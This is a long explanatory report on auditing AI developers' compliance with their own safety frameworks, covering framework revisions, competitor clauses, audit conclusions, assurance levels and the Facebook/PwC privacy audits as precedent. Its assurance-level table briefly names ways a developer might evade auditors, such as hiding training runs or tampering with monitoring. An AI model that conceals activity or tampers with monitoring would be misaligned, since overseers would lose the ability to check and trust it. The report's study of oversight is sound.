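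An auditor who writes the requirements later reviews their own work, and may be slow to admit that a definition was poor. The risk is greater if the auditor also designs the developer's controls. The European Commission lists consulting on or developing a platform's internal controls among the services that can compromise an auditor's independence. A developer that hires a firm to write its control framework should therefore hire a different one to review it.

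Measuring compliance is a separate task from defining it. The auditor measures compliance in what the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, calls a "direct" engagement, but someone else may still define it. For example, an auditor could count all 14 releases itself and still use the developer's definition of a model.

The developer and the auditor could also agree on the requirements together. In ICAEW's banking guidance, management is responsible for developing criteria that are relevant, complete and free from bias. The people preparing the information, the assurance provider and potentially the recipient of the report then agree on them. ICAEW also notes that when an auditor checks royalty payments, the parties to the contract may need to agree on what its clauses mean. Because one party pays the other, each has a reason to resist a reading that favours the other. An AI developer and the auditor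 it pays have less reason to disagree, so a major customer or an independent research group should take part too.

This joint approach is probably the most practical for now. The developer would write the first draft, the auditor would challenge it without taking over the drafting, and the users' representative would have to agree to the final version. They should finish before the audit period begins. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends "pre-registration", a scientific practice in which researchers fix their questions, metrics and criteria for success before they know the results. For the hypothetical developer, that means settling whether updates count before it releases any of the 14.

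Unlike the others, a regulator could set the same definitions for every developer. Banks already have common definitions to some extent. The European Banking Authority writes detailed technical standards, which the European Commission endorses. It also publishes answers to banks' questions about interpretation, which are persuasive but not binding. Nothing comparable exists for safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there are no standardised external audits of compliance with them.

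Translating twelve differently worded frameworks, and keeping up with every revision, would be a lot of work for a regulator. It could start by defining terms that most of the frameworks share, for example by specifying when an update counts as a new model. Even non-binding definitions would be useful, because a developer that chose a different one could be expected to explain why in its basis of preparation.

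## Auditing commitments the developer can change

Agreeing on testable requirements before an audit period only helps if the auditor can track what the framework says during that period. Anthropic put five new versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, and two of them were in force for only 27 days each. An audit of that calendar year would cover at least six versions, including the one in force on 1 January.

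Developers can change the commitments in their safety frameworks without a regulator's approval, though lawmakers require them to publish and explain certain changes. A developer can therefore comply with its framework by removing a commitment before breaking it, as well as by keeping it.

### Who approves a change, and who hears about it

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a change log. It could therefore publish a weaker version and rely on it the same day. Since April 2026 the trust has had to approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports, but it still can't veto changes to the policy.

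OpenAI promises to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The amendment procedure sets no deadline for publishing a new version and doesn't require OpenAI to give reasons for changes, although OpenAI listed twelve key changes in the April 2025 version.

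Illinois will require a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California's SB 53 has the same 30-day rule, and New York's RAISE Act follows the same template. Developers that sign the EU code of practice must keep a changelog that explains how and why they updated the framework, with a version number and date. They must also give the European Commission's AI Office the update within five business days of confirming it. None of these rules requires notice before a change takes effect.

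The developer is also the first to judge whether a change is "material". In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders its security had to stop, and its public log described this as a minor revision to a footnote. A company that considered a similar change minor today might decide that the state rules didn't apply.

The state rules may not cover the document a developer is changing, because Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents to meet their legal duties, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal use of models. If Calvin is right, some of Anthropic's strongest promises are in the document with less legal protection against quiet changes.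 An auditor should ask the developer which document it treats as its legal framework.

Some promises appear in neither document. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes voluntary steps that Anthropic, which Amodei runs, hopes "to formalize over time". One earlier promise was to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. No amendment procedure applies to a promise in an essay, so an audit will cover it only if someone adds it to the criteria by name and date.

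### How Anthropic's promises have changed

The change logs in versions 3.0 and 3.4 of the policy, together with the texts themselves, show what Anthropic altered.

| Date | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Full assessments after at most three months of improvements to a model | After at most six months | Looser |
| 31 March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Looser |
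| 14 May 2025 | Security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Looser |
| 24 February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors | Looser |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic consults the trust on outside reviewers | The trust must approve them | Stricter |
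| 26 May 2026 | Biological threshold: significant help towards a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19 | Replacing scarce world-class experts, for a catastrophe at least comparable to COVID-19 | Mixed |
| 8 July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see unredacted Risk Reports | At least 200 employees see them | Looser, but easier to test |

Anthropic missed a testing deadline before its October 2024 revision extended the limit from three months to six. In its public log, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late. It also admits that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer, a requirement that the revision dropped. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal, which is plausible for the three-day delay. An auditor would still have to report the late tests, because the three-month limit applied at the time.

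Anthropic changed its policy twice in spring 2025, shortly before it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. In March it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next level, ASL-4, by the time it developed ASL-3 models, explaining that dangerous abilities don't come grouped in neat levels. The change log inside the policy records the dropped promise. The public log includes the new promise to reconsider thresholds but not the one it replaced, so an auditor who relied on the public log would have missed that Anthropic had weakened its commitment.

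On 14 May, Anthropic relaxed its security requirement for people inside the company who might steal a model. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. It also argued that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. This is an argument about risk, and Anthropic published it. But the company activated the safeguards later that month, so the change came just before it had to meet the requirement. An auditor can't tell from the published documents whether the argument or the deadline prompted the change. Board papers and drafts might show when staff first raised the idea, and whether they already knew that they could not meet the old requirement.

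Anthropic made its largest change on 24 February 2026. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) explains that Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with the current split between company plans and industry-wide recommendations.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, since models passed the quick biology tests but longer studies remained inconclusive. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the higher safeguards, such as a level of security that the research organisation RAND describes as "currently not possible", might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this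 would have undermined the policy's purpose. An executive quoted by Semafor saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic had broken its promises by abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A second post with the same title added that people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. It described the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since the company can change the contents at any time.

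Anthropic says it changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels, but they were close to at least one of them. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case on the risks of misalignment, but not automatically a pause. Anthropic had already published a similar report voluntarily. The timing therefore gives the critics some support, but it doesn't show that Anthropic changed the policy to escape an imminent pause.

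Anthropic has since reworded the research threshold twice. In February, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, after readers pointed out the ambiguity, Anthropic explained that it meant the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July, it replaced the fixed baseline with the current, more complicated comparison. It also specified that the threshold would not be met if progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been.

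That last revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date to which the August Risk Report applies. METR considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the revised threshold. An audit covering the first half of the year would have to determine separately whether they had crossed the February version. The company is considering another update, to preserve human control over how it develops new models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

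### Promises that move with competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements after a competitor's risky release. If it does so, it must also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

Suppose a developer with this clause normally requires a filter that stops 95 of 100 test attacks, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model whose filter stops 60. The developer could lower its own requirement to 61 if it judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A second weak model would give attackers another option if the rival later improves its filter or bans them, though the developer might argue that attackers would use the rival's model anyway. An auditor could check the public announcement and, if the rival allowed the tests, compare the two filters, but would struggle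 to verify the judgement about overall risk.

OpenAI said the clause clarified its focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an online forum, argues more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that its safeguards work. A developer that never set a required level of confidence can relax its standard without amending its framework.

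Another part of OpenAI's framework relies on future amendments. If a model reaches the Critical level, the April 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The company can therefore end a halt by completing its own framework. That is reasonable if the new safeguards are good, but an auditor needs to know when OpenAI specified them and when it found that Astra had reached the Critical level.

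OpenAI may lower its fixed requirement if a rival is careless, while Anthropic promises more if its rivals are careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments for safety, it will match or exceed their protection and delay its own work until it can. This duty does not arise if even one of those competitors is careless. If a competitor adopts a single better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

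Under version 3.0, the board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This approval is one of the few parts of a competitor clause that are easy to audit, because an auditor can verify it without access to a competitor's models.

### A safeguard dropped two days before release

A hypothetical developer promises in version 1 of its framework to add a filter for weapons-related requests before releasing any model that reaches the framework's biological threshold. On 20 April, tests show that a new model has reached the threshold. On 1 May, the board approves version 2, which drops the filter requirement and takes effect immediately. On 3 May, the developer releases the model without the filter.

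| Version the auditor applies to the release | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The one in force when the model reached the threshold, 20 April | Breach |
| The one in force on the day of release, 3 May | Complied |
| The one in force at the end of the year | Complied |
| The one in force on 3 May, if any weakening needs 30 days' notice | Breach, since version 2 would start on 31 May |

The second verdict is the most accurate as a finding of fact. Version 1 prohibited a release without a filter, and no release happened while that version was in force. Applying it on 3 May would mean enforcing a rule the developer had validly repealed. An auditor who looked only at the year-end version would reach the same verdict but might never find out that the developer had promised a filter.

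With a slightly different version 1, the developer could have broken its promise before revising it. If version 1 had required the filter within a week of the test result, the developer would have broken its promise on 27 April, and a revision four days later could not undo that. The same would be true if version 1 had required the filter before employees used the model and some had begun using it on 25 April.

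The public might find out about the change late. A developer with Anthropic's publication rule would have to publish version 2 by 1 May, two days before the release. Under the 30-day rule in the state laws, the deadline would be 31 May, four weeks after the release. Until then, customers could be reading about a filter that the model doesn't have. Leaving version 1 online could be a misleading statement about compliance, which Illinois prohibits, but the developer could avoid this by posting version 2 with a short justification on the day of release.

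### What the auditor can do about it

The auditor should keep a copy of the framework version named in the contract, since a developer can replace a page on its website. The contract also has to cover later versions. The auditor should usually test each period against the version in force at the time and list every version with its date in the report. Using version 1 for the whole year is simpler, but the auditor would then report breaches of rules that the developer had good reasons to correct.

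An auditor needs separate tests only for the clauses that changed between versions, and most clauses stay the same through most revisions. For example, one version lasted 27 days, too short to test Anthropic's promise of a Risk Report every three to six months. But the promise stayed the same from one version to the next, so an auditor can test it across all of them.

The auditor should then report every weakening, whether or not the developer relied on it. In the example, the auditor would write that the release complied with version 2, that version 1 would have prohibited it, and that the developer made the change eleven days after the model reached the threshold. To find the weakenings, the auditor has to compare the full texts. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and versions 3.1 to 3.3, but its log has none for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. For a rewrite,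 the auditor can list every promise in the old version and record whether the new one keeps, changes or drops it.

Some changes can't simply be labelled stronger or weaker. Anthropic's biological threshold of May 2026 is harder for a model to meet, because the model must now replace a scarce expert rather than just help, but the threshold covers less extreme catastrophes. The auditor should print the old and new texts and explain what each would cover. Anthropic already does some of this reporting. Its August Risk Report has a section on policy changes since the previous report, and its archive of Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified.

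A developer can also change what a clause requires without changing its text. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy. When the company told investors in November that it had met the research threshold, Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. An auditor should ask for a dated record of interpretations and treat any new interpretation like a revision.

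Auditors can also use the amendment procedure as a criterion, and it is a fairly good one. For each of Anthropic's revisions, an auditor could look for the proposal, the board's approval, evidence that the board consulted the trust, the time of publication and a complete entry in the change log. For OpenAI, the auditor could check that the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and that the yearly review took place. In the example, if the board had actually approved version 2 on 4 May and dated it 1 May, the release would have breached version 1. A flawless procedure can still produce a bad revision, so a favourable finding would not show whether the revision was good.

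A notice period would change the developer's behaviour as well as the audit report. The auditor can't impose one on the framework, but a regulator could, and a large customer could ask for one in its contract. It should apply only to changes that weaken the framework, because nobody benefits from waiting 30 days for a better safeguard. It might need an exception for emergencies, such as when a required safeguard turns out to create a danger of its own. Without a notice period, whoever commissions the audit can still require the developer to send the auditor proposed changes before the board votes on them. The auditor could then ask, while the old commitment still applied, which models the change would affect.

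### How much freedom to revise is reasonable

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) makes the best-known case for revisable frameworks. Nuclear regulators can quantify a limited set of accidents, and drug regulators can test a medicine's effects on patients. The concern with AI is about future systems, so nobody can yet study one that gives substantial help with a catastrophic weapon, or count past incidents. By the time clear evidence exists, the risk may already be significant.

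Karnofsky thinks mature risk management could take decades. Delaying AI until then seems unrealistic, and developing it without restrictions seems unwise. The alternative is to publish rough commitments early, then test and improve them, much as technology companies do with their products. In 2024, Google DeepMind called its first framework "exploratory" and expected it to change significantly. On this view, critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and eventually resolve the open questions.

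The argument explains several of the revisions well. Anthropic learned that a three-month interval led to rushed tests, and readers pointed out that its research threshold had two meanings. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. If developers could not revise their first attempts, they would probably publish fewer and vaguer promises, and an auditor who treated each revision as a failure would encourage this.

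But a promise to stop is valuable mainly when stopping is hard. If the developer can withdraw the promise then, outsiders learn only what it intended to do before the promise became hard to keep. The customers, employees and officials who relied on it would have been better off with a weaker promise that the developer was sure to keep. Karnofsky's comparison with products doesn't answer this objection, because improving a flawed product benefits its users, while removing a safeguard may only shift a risk onto the public.

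The first argument supports changes that come from learning about models, tests or safeguards, including some that loosen a rule, such as dropping a test that measured nothing useful. The objection applies to changes that free a developer from a duty because it has become burdensome, particularly when a model is at or near the threshold. Clauses that depend on what competitors do fall between the two. OpenAI at least announced its conditions in advance, so readers could give the promise less weight from the beginning.

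Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment is the hardest case. Karnofsky, who advocated the change according to thezvi, endorses the move from specific commitments to aspirational goals. Anthropic had learned that governments and competitors had not acted as it had hoped, but that lesson was mostly about how hard the commitment would be to keep alone, and much less about whether its models would be safe without it. The May 2025 change on insiders is closer to ordinary learning because it rested on an analysis of who might cause harm and how, though its timing raises the same suspicion.

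A developer could accommodate both arguments by applying a weaker rule only to models that have not yet reached the relevant threshold. In the example, version 2 could take effect on 1 May for future models, but the model of 20 April would still need its filter. The developer would sometimes have to meet a requirement for one model even though it now considered the requirement pointless. If the requirement was pointless and not just expensive, the developer could ask outside experts to confirm that before granting an exception, and the auditor could report the exception and the reasons for it.

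## Wording the conclusion and reading it

Most people will read only the auditor's conclusion, however carefully the auditor defines the safety framework's terms and tracks its versions. Under ISAE 3000, the conclusion can take four forms.

| Conclusion | When the auditor gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified ("clean") | No material problem | The developer kept every commitment, apart from one report that was a day late |
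| Qualified | A material problem with limited effects | The developer complied "except for" releasing one untested model |
| Adverse | A breach with material and pervasive effects | The developer released most of its models untested |
| Disclaimer | Missing evidence with possible effects that are material and pervasive | The developer lost its testing records, so the auditor reaches no conclusion |

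A problem is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of the report's users. It is pervasive if it affects many parts of the subject, affects a large share of it, or is fundamental to understanding it. Missing evidence can also lead to a qualified conclusion if its possible effects are limited.

A developer that broke a commitment can still receive a clean conclusion. The auditor may give a conclusion on the developer's conduct or on the developer's statement about it. If the statement admits the breach, it is accurate. Where the contract specifically calls for a conclusion on the statement, IAASB rules allow a clean one, provided the auditor draws attention to the admitted breach.

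### Reasonable and limited assurance

An auditor who gives reasonable assurance states a positive opinion: "In our opinion, the developer complied, in all material respects, with its framework." With limited assurance, the auditor reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the developer didn't comply.

The second wording reflects less work. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the testing team and check a few releases. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would normally check more releases and examine the controls meant to stop untested ones. A limited assurance report must say that the assurance is "substantially lower". However, if an auditor learns of a possible material breach, for example because an engineer mentions an untested release, the auditor has to investigate it at either level.

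The materiality threshold is the same for limited and reasonable assurance, because it depends on what users need to know. A client can't switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because the auditor couldn't find enough evidence for the higher level.

Lowering the level of assurance doesn't fix unsuitable criteria, because the level describes how sure the auditor is that the developer met them. If a framework doesn't define "model", an auditor could spend a year examining every release and still not know which ones should count. Gathering less evidence for a lower level of assurance wouldn't solve that problem.

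### When the criteria turn out to be unsuitable

If an auditor discovers this kind of problem after accepting the work and doesn't withdraw, paragraph 43 of ISAE 3000 requires a qualified conclusion, an adverse conclusion or a disclaimer.

The choice depends partly on whether the criteria are likely to mislead users. If they are, the conclusion should be qualified or adverse. For example, a developer's definition of "model" might exclude updates that its customers would expect it to test. A qualified conclusion would probably be enough if this affected one commitment out of thirty, but the conclusion should be adverse if most of the framework relied on the definition. Criteria can also be unsuitable without misleading anyone, as when a developer promises to act "promptly" without defining the word. In that case the auditor would give a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer.

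Even suitable criteria may have been designed for a specific purpose. If so, paragraph 69(f) requires the auditor to alert readers to this and say that the resulting information may not suit another purpose. The auditor should include this alert even if the developer argues that its framework is a general public document, because a framework that a company wrote to manage its own releases may be a poor guide for a hospital deciding whether to buy the model.

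The auditor doesn't have to state in the alert who wrote the criteria. The auditor must identify the criteria in the report, but is only advised to disclose their source, explain why criteria that aren't established are suitable, and list any significant interpretations. Whoever commissions the audit should make these disclosures a condition of the contract.

### AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposed a separate scale for AI companies. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit provides.

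| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; testing of one system from outside, with a few internal documents | In three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal safety documents, sample logs and interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for one deployment | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment |
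| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision | The auditor can see all major training runs and found no hidden ones above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Hardware checks and logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody designing the checks knew about |

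The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It very roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AAL-1 roughly matched practice at the time. The paper projected that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be feasible during 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

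A higher AAL improves the evidence but not, by itself, the criteria. The hypothetical developer tested all six of its new models but only three of its eight updates. An AAL-1 auditor, looking at one system, might never hear about the updates. An AAL-2 auditor could find some of the five untested ones in release records, an AAL-3 auditor would probably find all of them, and an AAL-4 auditor should find them even if the developer tried to hide them. But if the developer's definition of "model" excludes updates, none of the five is a breach, and the AAL-4 auditor could report with great confidence that the developer had tested all six of its models.

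Better evidence can help indirectly. An auditor with access to internal messages might find that the developer's own engineers call updates "models", which would make the narrow definition harder to defend. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet. It would also let auditors set their own criteria for success, but it doesn't tie this to an assurance level. A report should therefore state the assurance level and the source of the criteria separately.

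The names can also cause confusion. AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", but by the paper's own account, such work wouldn't qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. An auditor who uses the phrase should say which scale it comes from.

### Two conclusions on the same facts

An auditor of the hypothetical developer could write:

> In our opinion, the developer complied, in all material respects, with its commitment to test frontier models before deployment.

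Or the auditor could write:

> In our opinion, the developer tested all six new models before deployment, as its framework requires, but this conclusion does not cover updates. The developer wrote the framework, which does not define "models", and told us that it counts only new ones. We used that definition. The developer also released eight substantial updates and tested three of them. If we had counted these, the result would have been 9 of 14 and our conclusion would have been adverse. We did not examine whether the tests could detect dangerous abilities or whether the framework keeps risk acceptably low.

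Both wordings are based on the same evidence. A customer who read the first would reasonably assume that the developer had tested the version now in use, which may be one of the five untested updates. Linking to the framework wouldn't help, because it doesn't contain the definition.

The second version mentions updates in its first sentence because a developer will probably quote only that sentence in a press release. The developer might also put a "framework compliant" badge on its website. ISAE 3000 requires an auditor who reports using a symbol to make a written report readily available alongside it, but many visitors will never open the report.

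If the developer had told customers that it tests every update, its narrow definition would be misleading, and the auditor shouldn't give a clean conclusion based on it, even if the report openly explains the choice. It would be better to count the updates. Missing 5 of 14 releases is enough to justify an adverse conclusion on that commitment, though perhaps only a qualified one on the framework as a whole.

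The second version includes its last sentence because readers can easily mistake a compliance review for an adequacy review. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the Illinois audits as "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds like a judgement on safety, but the audits concern compliance. By contrast, a federal bill from July 2026 would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

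### What "substantially complied" can mean

Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to report whether a developer has "substantially complied", but it sets no threshold for materiality. The auditor's choice of threshold may also determine how much the public learns. According to Levi and colleagues, an auditor who finds that the developer did not substantially comply must explain each deviation. Cooley describes a duty to identify "material deviations". On the first reading, an auditor who finds substantial compliance might not have to list any deviations, and on the second, the auditor might have to list only the material ones. The safest course is to list every deviation that isn't trivial, whatever the overall verdict.

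Interpreting "substantially" as the share of commitments kept can produce rankings that few readers would agree with. Suppose two developers each have 100 commitments. The first publishes ten documents one day late and keeps the other 90 commitments. The second keeps 99 but releases a model without the promised test for biological weapons. The second developer would score higher, 99% against 90%.

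The alternative is to weigh each breach by its importance, which is closer to ISAE 3000. In one of the IAASB's examples, a company complies with nine provisions of a law and breaches a tenth. The auditor has to consider how significant the tenth provision is and how it relates to the others. The seriousness of the consequences and whether the company acted intentionally also matter. Small lapses can add up, so an auditor should ask why the ten documents were late before dismissing each one.

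The attorney general is one of the main users of an Illinois report and can seek a penalty for a single violation. Even small breaches could therefore influence a user's decision, which is a reason to set a low threshold.

ISAE 3000 allows the criteria to discuss materiality and treats that discussion as a frame of reference for the auditor. A developer could therefore try to set the materiality threshold itself, for example by writing into its framework that missing up to 10% of required tests is not material. The auditor should be as sceptical of this clause as of any other criterion the developer sets, because it weakens every testing commitment.

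An auditor can avoid some of these difficulties by setting the threshold before testing begins, publishing it, and giving a separate conclusion on each major commitment, which ISAE 3000 permits. A serious failure in biological testing would then receive its own adverse conclusion instead of being averaged with the results for other commitments.

### When readers can't see the criteria

Criteria must be available to the intended users, who otherwise can't tell what a favourable conclusion means. Redaction can hide the criteria from them. In Illinois, the auditor sees unredacted versions of the documents a developer publishes, as WSGR Data Advisor notes, but the public doesn't. An auditor could therefore report that a developer met a security commitment whose main sentence is blacked out in the public version.

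Redacting evidence is often justified. The public doesn't need the list of prompts that got past a safeguard, and publishing it would be dangerous. It is harder to justify redacting the criteria. A developer could publish a commitment to block 95% of test attacks without revealing the attacks, and a definition of "models" that excludes updates contains no security secrets.

Some criteria have to stay secret, such as a rule that reveals exactly how a company detects intruders. ISAE 3000 allows criteria that only certain users can see, but the report must alert readers to this. The auditor could give one conclusion on the public commitments and another, for people with access, on the secret ones. If even state officials receive only a redacted report, the second conclusion might have no reader outside the company, and the auditor should say so.

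The developer writes the summary, which creates another risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the auditor attest that a published summary is fair, and that an arbitrator settle disputes about redactions. A customer or regulator could ask for both. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction protected a secret or hid something embarrassing.

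### A checklist for readers

- **Who wrote the criteria?** If the developer did, the auditor should explain why they are suitable.
- **Which version did the auditor use?** Look for a version number, a date and a list of any commitments the developer weakened during the period.
- **What did the audit leave out?** Check for missing models, risks, commitments and internal uses, and for redacted criteria.
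- **Who interpreted the vague parts?** The report should give the definitions and say whether the parties agreed on them before they knew the results.
- **What deviations did the auditor find?** Look for numbers, such as 9 of 14, and for the threshold the auditor used to decide what was material.
- **Did the auditor examine adequacy?** If the report doesn't say so, assume that the auditor checked only whether the developer kept its promises.

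## Companies in other fields audited against their own terms

Regulators of privacy, online platforms and offshore oil have all relied on audits in which the company wrote some of the criteria. Several of these schemes are old enough for outsiders to compare the auditors' conclusions with facts that emerged later. In one, Facebook received a clean report for the period when it learned of its largest privacy scandal. In a British offshore scheme, the independent checker can formally object to the company's criteria.

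### Facebook's nine assertions

In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy programme "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks and protect users' information. An independent professional had to assess the programme after the first 180 days and then every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

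The FTC's order required the assessor to list the privacy controls, explain why they suited Facebook's size, activities and data, explain how they met or exceeded the order's requirements, and certify that they worked. The two explanations required the assessor to do something close to an adequacy review.

PwC's first assessment, which Facebook (2013) sent to the FTC, used "company-specific criteria" that Facebook's management had written as nine assertions. They covered responsibility for the programme, risk assessment, staff awareness, notice and consent, use and deletion of data, security, outside developers, service providers and monitoring. Four largely repeated the FTC's order. For example, the order required Facebook to put one or more employees in charge of the programme, and the first assertion was that it had done so.

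PwC relied on Facebook's management for its criteria but collected some of its evidence itself. A team of thirteen spent fifteen weeks at Facebook's headquarters, held more than 65 meetings and inspected documents and data. It tested whether the controls existed and operated. To explain why the controls suited a company like Facebook, PwC said that management had developed the criteria on the basis of the company's size, activities and data, which doesn't explain why the criteria were good enough.

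PwC also excluded Facebook's compliance with privacy laws from its assessment. In its opinion, the controls gave reasonable assurance of protecting users' privacy, "based upon" the programme described in management's assertion. A reader could easily miss how much that phrase limited the opinion.

### The Cambridge Analytica years

From 2014, a researcher used a quiz app to collect data on Facebook users and their friends, up to 87 million people in all, and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2015) covers the period when the collection began, and its *Report of Independent Accountants* (2017) covers the period when Facebook learned of the transfer. Both reports used company-specific criteria. For the two years to February 2017, PwC again concluded that Facebook's controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". After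 the scandal became public, the privacy group EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy of the 2017 report through a freedom of information request.

The published report doesn't make clear whether Facebook told PwC what it knew, according to Black America Web's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018). If Facebook didn't, PwC lacked important evidence, but the criteria may have allowed a clean conclusion even with it.

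In the 2013 version, the assertion on outside developers was that Facebook gave them personal information only for purposes it had told users about, and with users' "implicit or explicit" consent. Users could stop their friends' apps from collecting their data, but the setting was hard to find. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto argued that Facebook had not met the order's requirements because it buried consent in privacy settings. Facebook could have replied that anyone who left the setting alone had consented implicitly. Both positions fit the assertion's wording, so this criterion would have failed ICAEW's test for vague rules.

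Facebook had rules against developers passing data on, and controls meant to detect serious misuse. The examples it gave in 2013 were user complaints and a check for apps without a working link to a privacy policy. Neither was likely to expose a developer who quietly sold a copy of the data. The public version of PwC's assessment blacks out the detailed controls and the tests of them, so outsiders can't tell whether Facebook had a better control.

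In June 2015, FTC staff questioned the scope of the work and asked for PwC to "verify in detail" how the latest assessment had covered the companies Facebook had bought. Facebook (2015) replied that its programme consisted of nine assertions and 61 controls, and that the order covered only the practices of Facebook, Inc. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, its client, and confirmed that it had left out affiliates that operated independently, except where they used Facebook's controls.

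The FTC asked about acquisitions again in 2017. This time Facebook pointed to a control it had introduced in 2015 specifically to assess their risks, and PwC confirmed that it had tested the control. The timing suggests that the FTC's questions may have helped to improve the criteria. But the FTC had to find the gap itself, after the assessment was over, because PwC had given a clean opinion without drawing attention to it.

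### How circular were the assessments?

The best-known criticism comes from Gray (2018), a lawyer who had worked at the FTC. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, she examined the redacted assessments of Facebook and of Google, which was under a similar order. She argued that the assessments could be circular, because the assessor certifies a company's privacy programme on the basis of management's own assertion that the programme is reasonable. She quotes a security specialist who compared a similar certificate to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar.

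Google's assessment had only seven points, such as having a written privacy programme and employees who worked on it. An FTC official had said in 2011 that the agency didn't want an auditor who would "just rubber stamp" a company's procedures. Gray concluded that the assessments looked nothing like what FTC officials had described.

The high-jump comparison describes the criteria fairly but slightly understates the evidence. PwC did check whether Facebook met the criteria, and by its own account put a good deal of work into it. More interviews and larger samples would have made PwC more certain that the 61 controls operated, but would not have shown whether different controls would have protected users better.

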